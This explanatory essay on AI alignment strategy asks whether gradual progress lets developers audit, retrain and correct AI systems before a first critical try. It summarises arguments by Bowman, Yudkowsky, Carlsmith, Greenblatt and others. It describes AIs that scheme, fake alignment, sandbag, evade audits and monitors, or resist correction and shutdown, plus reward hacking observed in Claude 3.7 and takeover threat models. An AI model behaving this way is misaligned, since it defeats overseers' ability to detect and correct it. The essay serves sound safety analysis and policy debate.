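A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, took the argument further and denied that there will be a decisive AI. The commenter expects successive waves of AIs to take over more and more of the world's work and decisions, with no clear line between AIs that could seize power and AIs that could not. Because no single release would be decisive, none would have to be perfect. Developers would release imperfect AIs, observe the failures and fix them in later versions, as they did after Sydney.

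The commenter compared this to genetic engineering of humans. Engineered people might eventually surpass everyone else in every way, but there would be no single moment when someone built "the superhuman". They would gradually gain wealth and rise in companies and governments. At some point they might be able to seize power by force, but the commenter thinks they probably wouldn't.

Another participant replied that the book's argument is about a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure people could not survive, and that this need not involve the first superintelligence. One can answer that no critical try will ever come, because at every stage the rest of the world could contain a failure. Or one can accept that a critical try will come and argue that by then people will have the experience, institutions and AI help to get it right. The commenter with the genetic analogy made the first,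 stronger claim, but Shlegeris's argument requires only the second.

A further objection is that fixing one company's AIs helps little if other companies' untrustworthy AIs outcompete them. Unless the safety tax is close to zero, people would need a way to stop the untrustworthy ones from spreading. Others doubted that a gradual loss of control would ever produce a moment alarming enough to make people change course. If they are right, the world could pass the point of no return long before any AI openly seized power.

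### One round of correction

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a detailed account of what a correction would involve in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman doesn't expect developers to understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by design, so he proposes that they concentrate on catching and fixing their mistakes. The process runs:

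1. The developer trains a base model on a large body of data.
2. It trains the model further to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. At several points during that training, it audits the model with many different methods, such as examining the model's internal workings and prompting it in ways that draw it out of its usual role as an assistant.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, for example by reading training logs or testing earlier versions.
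5. It rewinds the further training as far as necessary, changes whatever seems to have caused the problem and trains again.
6. It repeats the process until the warning signs stop. If it keeps failing in the same way, it changes plan and explains as well as it can why alignment seems out of reach.
7. It releases the model and keeps monitoring it, and any serious warning sign sends it back to step 4.

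Claude 3.7 is a small example of this. Anthropic tested partly trained versions of the model, found reward hacking on programming tasks, and partly corrected it by adjusting the training.

Bowman hypothesises that the cycle of auditing and retraining will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which then shows no warning signs will very likely be aligned. He recognises that the second claim becomes weaker with each round. Every retraining favours models that pass the audits, and a model can pass either because it is aligned or because the audits miss its kind of misalignment.

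Some invented numbers show how much depends on the audits and on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose each audit method independently catches 70% of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. The developer retrains until a model passes every method. The chance that this model is aligned is then:

| Share of training attempts that produce an aligned model | Three audit methods | Six audit methods |
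|---|---|---|
| One in two | 97% | 99.9% |
| One in 100 | 27% | 93% |

With three methods, the developer would need about two attempts on average in the easier case and about 27 in the harder one. A long run of failures is therefore evidence that the model that finally passes may not be trustworthy. Real audits would do worse, because methods share blind spots and retraining may teach models to evade the audits. Bowman thinks developers with a full set of excellent methods could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the audits much, but with only two or three, even a handful of rounds might be too many.

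He proposes testing the audits by having researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past every method. If a model gets through, the audits need improvement. Catching every model would be weaker evidence that the audits work, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that the researchers did not try.

Bowman intends the process for AIs at about the level of human experts. He expects its assumptions to start failing with AIs that are substantially better than people at reasoning, which might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. By then, he expects developers to have trustworthy human-level AIs that can speed up safety research, so, like Greenblatt, he needs correction to work only until such AIs exist. But once direct control fails, the rewind in step 5 depends on the AI allowing it.

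### What the failures have to be like

People can keep correcting AIs only if they can see the failures. Bowman wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is encouraging, but misalignment that developers failed to notice would rarely appear in such a record.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect people to catch it, so it would wait to act until it could hide everything. He also expected that when an AI began avoiding actions its operators would object to, developers would probably misread this early sign as evidence of good behaviour. This is most worrying for AIs that already understand their situation. Shlegeris hopes that weaker ones will plot badly enough for people to notice.

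Each failure must also be survivable. Every AI failure so far has been, but nobody has yet had to recover from a failure by AIs able to take over. Experience with weaker AIs is valuable only if enough of it still applies to AIs with that ability. Repetition alone cannot guarantee this, and Shlegeris agrees that some risk will always remain. He aims to have AIs that aren't working against their developers when they first become able to take over, so that gaining the ability changes their behavior little.

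Finally, failures must be informative, so that fixing one generation makes the next less likely to fail. The critic who expected fixes to hold for another tenfold increase in effective compute said that a run of strange new behaviours, one at each tenfold increase, would undermine that expectation if researchers could not find them in weaker models even when they knew what to look for. The critic knew of few such cases, and thought researchers could have discovered most of the surprises so far in much weaker models if they had looked. Yudkowsky answered that what people noticed in time matters more than what they could have noticed.

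People must also act on what they learn. Bowman allows that aligning a human-level AI might be very slow and expensive, with each round throwing away much of a costly training run. In that case, he says, his approach works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time. Yudkowsky doubts that an obvious warning would be enough to secure that time. He points to Covid, when governments were plainly alarmed but, in his view, still did not take basic steps such as building more vaccine factories.

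## The case that slow progress does not remove the dangerous step

Yudkowsky accepts that there may be many small AI failures that people survive and can learn from. He objects that none of these failures can come from an AI that was able to take over, which is the kind of AI people most need to understand.

People who agree with Yudkowsky often add that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would also be nearly able to escape correction, but a person can believe either claim without the other. If he is right about the failures, an untested step remains however slowly AI improves, though the step might be easy. If useful AIs are nearly always dangerous, people will also have little help preparing for that step.

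### The dragon and the city

In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, Shlegeris singled out a passage of MIRI's essay that he thought depended on a fast takeoff. In it, MIRI claimed that many problems of aligning a superintelligence don't appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous, so people would have to solve them on the first critical try, with little time to iterate. Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI to a growing dragon.

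Slow progress lets developers learn a great deal from weaker AI systems, but everything they learn comes from systems that people could still overpower. Once an AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, the developers' safety methods have to work on it the first time.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the dragon takes ten years to mature instead of a day. The keepers can study the young dragon for longer, but they still have no experience with a grown one. He also supposed that there are a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believes it will serve him. The city can then learn only from groups of dragons that it could still defeat. He concluded that any plan for applying lessons from safe conditions to dangerous ones has some risk that the lessons will fail.

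Besides being more capable, an AI that could really take over has a reason to try that a weaker AI did not have, and it may know this. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a colleague's fitness to rule a country by making him the pretend dictator of a small town. He may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

Engineers in other fields rarely have to worry that a product will recognize a test and behave differently. A car, for example, doesn't try to work out whether it is in a crash test. Kokotajlo compares an AI to a space capsule whose software always runs with one setting during tests and another when astronauts are aboard. The engineers cannot read the code to see what the setting changes.

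Developers could try to convince an AI that a test was a real opportunity, but one participant in the discussion doubted that this would fool a superintelligence. Developers could also study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do if it had the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a prediction would rest on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested in the conditions that matter.

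Harms makes a similar argument in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replying to Collier's claim that continuous progress gives people more than one shot. If astronomers detected a killer asteroid late, he writes, humanity would have one real chance to deflect it, even if engineers had learned a lot from earlier space flights. There would be only one chance because the harm from a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Similarly, experience with weaker AIs is practice at a related and probably easier task.

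He still wants a long, slow period of such practice. He thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble the ones before it. That uncertainty worries him, but his argument that there is only one shot does not depend on it.

The asteroid is a less accurate comparison than the dragon. As a commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky pointed out, an asteroid sets a time limit. With enough warning, engineers could launch a mission, watch it fail and launch another, so more time would mean more attempts. A critical try is different because the attempt itself may prevent further ones. A misaligned superintelligence could stop people from building a corrected version, whether they had spent two years or twenty on the first.

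### Whether a critical try has to come

Carlsmith begins *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) by arguing that a possible irreversible failure is a reason for alarm only if there is also some reason to expect it. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try if the bottle might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones.

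He ties the critical try to the first decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, direct control fails and safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. The window also opens at this point. Whether people can prevent AIs from ever gaining such an advantage depends on which AIs would hold it.

| Who could disempower humanity | What a takeover requires | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
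|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Possible, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, though people could limit the AIs' chances to coordinate |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, since stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
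| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | They all seek power before people can correct the situation | Easier than in the short case, because people have longer to respond |

People would probably defend themselves against a single AI by relying on other AIs. To stop a superintelligent hacker, they may need another superintelligence working on security. The defending AIs would then hold much of the power, and all the AIs together might be able to take over even though none could do it alone. Carlsmith hopes that humans, simpler tools and technologies that favour defence could provide some of the protection, but he finds it worryingly hard to avoid relying on AIs.

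AIs could act at the same time without planning it together. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to join, either because it might succeed or because its failure would leave them worse off. People may be able to deal with one escape before the next if the two are six months apart, but are unlikely to if they are days apart.

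Speed therefore matters more in Carlsmith's account than in the story of the dragon. He thinks people can more easily keep any single AI from becoming dominant if none gains power very quickly, so gradual progress might prevent that kind of critical try altogether. But he still expects some group of AIs to gain a decisive advantage eventually if people keep developing and deploying them, and Yudkowsky's hundred dragons are meant to illustrate that case. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when the critical try is happening.

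The dangerous step may also happen more than once. Greenblatt, who thinks most of the difficulty lies in handing over to AIs that will do the job well, lists three things that people could call the first critical try: the whole project of handing over, the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the later superintelligence that those AIs build.

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AIs will build the next until one finds a dependable way to align all its successors. For a single critical try, allowing for the usual overoptimism of people running big projects, he would guess a two-thirds chance of success. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance that at least one fails is 56%. When he includes secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and pressure from competitors, he puts the chance that companies lose control in a race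 at 80% or 90%. These figures are his judgements, except the 56%, which is calculated from the two-thirds estimate.

He also explains how people could make a critical try less dangerous. They could test AIs in conditions very close to the real ones, so that the real attempt would no longer be a first try. Or they could add overlapping safeguards and monitoring, and reward AIs for cooperating, so that a failure would be less likely to be fatal.

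### Learning something and learning enough

In 2022, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He expected ordinary trial and error in experiments to teach researchers a lot about what works. On this view, gradual progress can leave people much better prepared for the critical try but does not remove it.

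Christiano was responding to MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that any of the difficulties would be impossible to solve if people had 100 years and unlimited retries. A commenter who reread the list in 2026 judged Christiano's summary a mild exaggeration, noting that Yudkowsky says people can gather information from weaker AIs but is extremely negative about how much it would help with dangerous ones.

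Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his cases is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe launched in 1992. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment on the ground and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but it lost contact with the probe after 330 days, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

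Yudkowsky argues that NASA would have failed sooner without its earlier work, but that it still had not learned enough to prevent the loss. A defender of the essay compared this to someone asking whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which doesn't deny that selling paintings brings in money.

Yudkowsky's second case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. French planners expected a German force to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to move its troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell. The German battalions arrived one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between them. Some commenters disputed details of this history but didn't think their objections defeated the argument.

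This case is evidence that gradual change can still be fatal, but also that speed matters, since a slower German advance would have given French troops time to arrive. Another commenter described all of Yudkowsky's cases as contests between how quickly a system goes off course and how quickly its operators can correct it. Slower AI progress helps if people can use the time to notice and repair faults, but less so when they cannot see the fault, as with the Mars Observer.

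Yudkowsky's remaining case, the Viking 1 lander, is the most relevant to the period when AI must stay correctable. Engineers could update the lander's software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake. An AI's willingness to accept correction is similar to that antenna. If one round of retraining damages that willingness and people no longer have direct control of the AI, they may never be able to retrain it again.

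However, none of these cases shows how often lessons about AI will fail to carry over. Greenblatt replied that the disagreement was about how much people can learn from weaker AIs, and that the essay did not settle it. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also accepts that there will be critical tries. He expects work with weaker AIs to lower the chance of catastrophe substantially, through safety experiments, better defences in the wider world and research done by the AIs themselves. How much it lowers the chance will depend on how long people have, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker AIs are to the dangerous ones.

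One commenter noted that both sides in a war have only one chance, yet one of them often wins. The Maginot Line failed because the German plan, which was equally untested, succeeded. An AI attempting a takeover could also make a mistake it had no chance to practise avoiding. But the commenter doubted that a failed attempt would lead to lasting protection against later ones, whereas a successful one could end human control for good.

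### When a risk becomes a probability

Shlegeris accepts that some risk always remains, but in the 2025 discussion he thought the dragon story did not justify Yudkowsky's conclusion that the lessons would *probably* fail. Conditions always change in some way, and a machine built in America usually still works in Australia, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that this particular change matters.

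Shlegeris thinks AIs' ability to take over matters mainly if they are already scheming. If they are not, he sees much less reason for things to go wrong just as they become able to take over, so he focuses on making sure they are not hostile at that point.

This answer moves the difficulty but does not remove it. Developers would have to establish that an AI was not hostile while it was still too weak to take over, and then trust that this remained true once it was strong enough. Shlegeris's argument assumes a much smaller change between these two stages than Yudkowsky expects, but it still requires that lessons from the first stage still apply in the second.

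Yudkowsky replied with an example meant to show why they wouldn't. Suppose 24 things change between conditions in which people survive their failures and conditions in which they don't. Careful researchers notice early signs of 12 of them. They imagine another six and deliberately produce them in the laboratory. The last six surprise everyone. Two-thirds of the solutions still work despite those surprises, but one-third fail, and everyone dies.

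A commenter asked why losing a third of the solutions should be fatal. That depends on whether developers need all of them. Suppose there are three safeguards, a number chosen for illustration, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of surviving the step. If all three have to work, the chance of safety is about 30%. If any one is enough, it is about 96%. If instead a single surprise disables either all three or none, the chance is two-thirds whether developers need all three or only one.

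Monitors can back each other up, because people can shut an AI down when any one of them raises the alarm. This helps much less if the AI learns to deceive every monitor at once, or if people can no longer stop it.

Participants also questioned Yudkowsky's two dozen changes, which included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, AIs together becoming smarter than humanity, AIs writing their own successors, and AIs gaining options they never had in training. The questioner expected such changes to come one at a time if progress was gradual, and Shlegeris said that machine learning does not usually produce many huge discontinuities. Yudkowsky asked whether they really expected the changes to be spaced so that each problem would be fixed before the next appeared.

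Nobody in the exchange had evidence for the number 24 or for the one-third failure rate. If the changes come separately, people can study several of them before AIs are able to take over. The exception is a real opportunity to take over, which weaker AIs cannot have. In that case, the dragon argument still holds, but its last step is smaller.

Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on more than the dragon argument. He doubted that Anthropic would succeed even with two extra years to test its ideas, and said that people in real life don't manage to solve so many unfamiliar problems under these conditions. He added that if a couple more years of testing were enough, there might be easier ways to get them than the worldwide halt that MIRI favours. His claim that extra time would not be enough is a judgement about human competence, and someone could reject it while accepting the whole dragon argument.

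### Whether an AI that can help is already dangerous

Most hopes for the window depend on AIs that can help with alignment before they can escape correction. Yudkowsky has long denied that an AI could be both weak enough to be safe and capable enough to protect the world from later AIs. In the 2026 essay he mocks the idea by imagining French generals who plan to kidnap a German infant and ask him how to defeat Germany. They would have to question him when he was old enough to predict what the German army would do but too young to think of lying. Yudkowsky says the difficulties would need an essay of their own, so here he illustrates the claim without arguing for it.

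The best argument for the claim is that an AI could use the skills alignment research requires against its own developers. It would have to understand how a more capable AI might deceive its developers, find weaknesses in the methods meant to contain that AI, and reason about how training changes an AI's aims. An AI that can automate the research may also be able to improve itself, and some people who share Yudkowsky's worries expect any AI able to do real science to far surpass humans almost immediately.

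Kokotajlo expects AIs to become dangerous before they can provide the most valuable kind of help, a method that aligns every later generation. He thinks the first AIs able to deceive a company into trusting them will not be able to find such a method quickly, and will find it much easier to make their successors smarter than to make them reliably aligned.

Control would then stop working before the handover level, though Greenblatt and Larsen tentatively expect otherwise in the *AI 2040* roadmap. They and Kokotajlo agree that the step matters, but disagree about whether people can get trustworthy help before it.

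Even if AIs are both useful and controllable only within a narrow range of capability, progress through that range need not be quick. Suppose, for illustration, that the range covers a tenth of the gap between one generation of models and the next. At one generation a year, it lasts about five weeks. At one generation every ten years, it lasts a year, and a developer that stopped inside it could stay as long as its competitors allowed. Slower progress would bring no benefit at all only if there were no such range, or if developers could not recognise it and stop there.

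The case that there is no range of capability in which AI is both useful and safe is strongest if "useful" means able to solve the whole problem. Weaker AIs can still run experiments, test monitors and strengthen computer security, as Marks expects. Their work could make the next AIs easier to control, so developers could safely use slightly stronger ones. How far this can go depends on how much of the problem can be broken into tasks that people can check. If the hard part is a conceptual breakthrough that only a very capable AI could make, better tools may bring people no closer to it.

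Better safeguards would also mean that an AI had to be more capable to take over, as would Carlsmith's proposals for keeping the rest of the world strong. Both could widen the useful range even if the skills needed for alignment research and for deception grew together.

An AI's abilities may not grow together. Shlegeris thought that Yudkowsky was treating different abilities as one, and developers can train an AI heavily in one skill and lightly in another. But alignment research requires some skill at deception, if only to recognise it, so developers can only partly separate the two.

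Before any AI is able to take over, researchers can investigate this by comparing how much an AI contributes to safety research with how often its attacks on their safeguards succeed in control tests. If the research contribution rises well before the attacks begin to succeed, there is a range of capability in which AI is useful for safety research but its attacks still fail in these tests. If the two rise together across several generations, Yudkowsky's side has the stronger argument. A scheming AI could hold back on both measures, so researchers would also need ways to make it show its full ability.

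## The case for lengthening the window by slowing development

Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree about what people could achieve in a few months, but both want more time than developers are likely to have. Advocates of slowing down say governments and companies can choose how much time there is. Competition limits how long any one developer can slow down, but an agreement that also bound its competitors would remove that limit.

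The main proposals for slowing development try to add time while control still works. If developers stopped only after control had failed, people would spend the added time alongside AIs that may refuse correction.

### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, A to E, that differ in how much political will there is to prevent a takeover. More political will means more time for safety work.

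| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Research at ten times the human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 100 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 1.7 to 7.5 years |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none | Very little |
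| E | Almost nobody | None | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

The last column is an illustration that assumes AIs speed up research tenfold. The 2026 forum post on early handover suggests that about this much speedup is possible while people still check the work closely. Its guess is that the whole job might take 25 to 125 years of research. Ten years would be enough to finish with close checking across most of that range. One to three years would be enough only if the job lay near the bottom of it. A company with nine months would fall far short, which helps explain why Greenblatt expects Plan C to end in a rapid and possibly "janky" handover.

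His risk estimates are personal judgements, and the plans differ in more than time. A world that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety and have more careful governments. So the gap between 7% and 75% doesn't measure how much a ten-year slowdown would reduce the risk from a careless developer.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, partly because of how likely he thinks each plan is. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Plan A had a 5% chance of happening and Plan D a 50% chance, work that cut the risk within Plan D by ten percentage points would lower the overall risk by five points, while the same cut within Plan A would lower it by only half a point. Political work could instead change which plan happens. Moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk by 68 points, so even a campaign with a 1% chance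 of doing so would lower the expected risk by about 0.7 points.

### What a decade would be for

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a ten-year slowdown year by year. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action. Larsen told Axios that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

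The American and Chinese governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take one or two years to develop. China has a reason to agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

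Companies keep training and selling AIs, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs reach the level of top human geniuses. These AIs then work on alignment inside data centres that should contain them even if they are hostile. Safety therefore depends on direct control for as long as the AIs remain untrustworthy.

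People first use the AIs to make the AIs more trustworthy, so that they do honest alignment research instead of faking it. People can then put far more AIs to work. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep running ordinary policy. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander thinks the AIs should take until 2100 if they need to.

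Alexander describes the pause at genius level as lasting about ten years. A pause that starts in the mid-2030s and ends around 2040 would last closer to five. Setting up the agreement and slowly raising the limit would take up the rest of the added decade. Even five years is about seven times the longest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C.

People would still experience rapid change during this slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement would forbid rapid takeoffs driven by automated AI research, but people could keep using the AIs they already had. The interview says the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

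The plan assumes that control will work on AIs as capable as the best human experts. If it doesn't, the two governments would be running an enormous number of AIs that could escape, and a longer pause would give those AIs more time to try.

### A halt, or a year or two

MIRI wants governments to stop much earlier. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing AI as companies now do, with governments monitoring large collections of chips under a treaty. MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four courses of action in a report on AI governance and prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* notes that, by Barnett and Scher's analysis, this course depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding.

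Having few conditions helps a plan only if each one is reasonably likely to be met. A plan that needs one condition with a 10% chance is worse than a plan that needs three independent conditions with a 60% chance each, which succeeds about 22% of the time.

Under Plan A, genius-level AIs do most of the research, whereas under a halt at today's level, people would have to do it with the AIs they already have. If the forum post's guess of 25 to 125 years applied to that work, a halt might have to last for decades. Someone who thinks genius-level AIs would escape or sabotage the research will still prefer the halt, because they don't expect the faster route to lead to trustworthy successors.

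Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

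Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too poor at deceiving people and acting on their own to be worth studying. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models have faults that researchers can learn from, and AIs have begun to help build their successors faster. His case for slowing down now therefore resembles Greenblatt's reason for saving a company's lead until its AIs are useful, although Amodei would start sooner.

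He proposes three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

These steps may take longer than Amodei's warning allows. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His answer, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that companies should start voluntarily because passing laws takes time.

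Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that researchers are not that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI help. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.

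How long a slowdown should last thus depends on how much research remains. At ten times the human pace, one or two extra years would allow 10 to 20 years' worth of human research, which is less than the forum post's lowest estimate of what remains. But Amodei claims only that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, which would be possible without finishing the research.

### What a waiting period gains

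Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes American legislation, including a speed limit on AIs that improve AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems.

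Lifland estimated how far each measure would postpone two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes for the longer period that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay is only about a twelfth to two-fifths of the year or two that Amodei asked for.

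The six-week training delay gains far less time. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. The company's researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks and can use them when training starts. If a slowdown stops only one part of the work, progress on the other parts can make up most of the lost time.

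Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic's models need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop the car rather than slow down slightly.

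The comparison assumes that developers cannot see the edge at any speed. If they can detect danger a short distance ahead, slowing down helps, and better tests make it help more. Lifland also sees some value in practising the 14-day rule, since a company that had tried it would find a longer one easier to adopt.

### When others don't slow down

MacAskill objects that stopping the leading companies gives others time to catch up. If development resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more developers would be at the frontier. Suppose each of them has a 90% chance of holding back when its AIs look dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that every developer holds back is then 90% if there is one and 59% if there are five.

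For this reason Amodei will not accept a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy. A unilateral slowdown can safely last only as long as the lead over China. Lifland accepts such a slowdown as a fallback. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would have American developers go as slowly as they could without losing, and try to slow China down as well.

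An agreement that covered everyone would remove this objection. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on who else stops. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound all the relevant countries. Mowshowitz also thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, so it could be more cautious even if no other country slowed down.

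Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that President Xi called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than inspecting each other's data centres.

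A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario assumed too much political agreement. American leaders would have to accept by about 2028 that superintelligence was coming, and see it as inseparable from relations with China. The commenter also doubted that a government that believed this would leave the technology in private hands, as the scenario does. The objection is a reason to think Plan A less likely, and so to prepare for shorter leads too. It doesn't show that the plan is bad, because the AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation.

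### If the agreement breaks down

The slowdown in the scenario is not meant to last much longer than a decade or two. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons, and the most important is that agreements end. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but none is still in force. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. This is a stronger objection to a halt that needs decades than to Plan A. But even an agreement that collapsed after seven years would have given people seven years of research, and they would keep what they had learned.

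Cheating also limits how long a slowdown can last. A government could secretly use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed to train a dangerous military AI. By the scenario's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and methods reduce the equipment needed for training, and eventually someone could train a dangerous AI with too little equipment for inspectors to notice.

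Waiting also exposes people to other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AIs might help prevent. Alexander proposes waiting until the yearly reduction in AI risk no longer outweighs the added danger from everything else. He expects that to take decades at most.

### Starting earlier, with fewer chips

MacAskill instead leans towards slightly faster progress now, so that takeoff begins while chips are scarce. AIs need chips to run experiments, so with fewer chips a software-only takeoff would also run out of improvements sooner. He even says it would have been good if researchers had discovered human-level software in 1956, at the conference that founded the field. Progress would then have had to wait for people to build the computers, which is slower and easier to control than improving software.

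Suppose, for illustration, that the world's chip stock triples every year and that the speed of a takeoff rises with the square root of that stock. A takeoff that starts two years later has nine times the chips and goes three times as fast, so it lasts six months instead of 18. People gain 24 months before the takeoff and lose 12 during it. If AI help made each of those lost months as productive as five ordinary months of safety research, starting later would lose the equivalent of 60 months of research and gain 24.

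With other numbers the later start would be better, and MacAskill says he keeps changing his mind. His argument for hurrying applies only to the period before a takeoff. He thinks people should slow the takeoff itself, and that how it happens matters much more than when. If Amodei is right that AIs began to accelerate their own development in 2026, that argument may no longer apply.

How a pause treats chips matters for the same reason. If governments freeze AI capabilities but let factories keep producing chips, companies will have far more computing power when the pause ends, and progress could then be faster than if nobody had paused. Governments could avoid this by limiting chip production, halting research on better chips or destroying part of the existing stock. Such a pause could make the eventual takeoff slower as well as later.

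Plan A does nearly the opposite. In the scenario, Americans receive a yearly payment tied to the output of computing power, which rises 64-fold, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Inspectors would be watching the chips, and people would have had years of help from genius-level AIs. But if the agreement collapsed in 2036, each side could seize the data centres on its own territory and race with those AIs and a much larger stock of chips.

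## How long the window lasts under slow, fast and software-only takeoff

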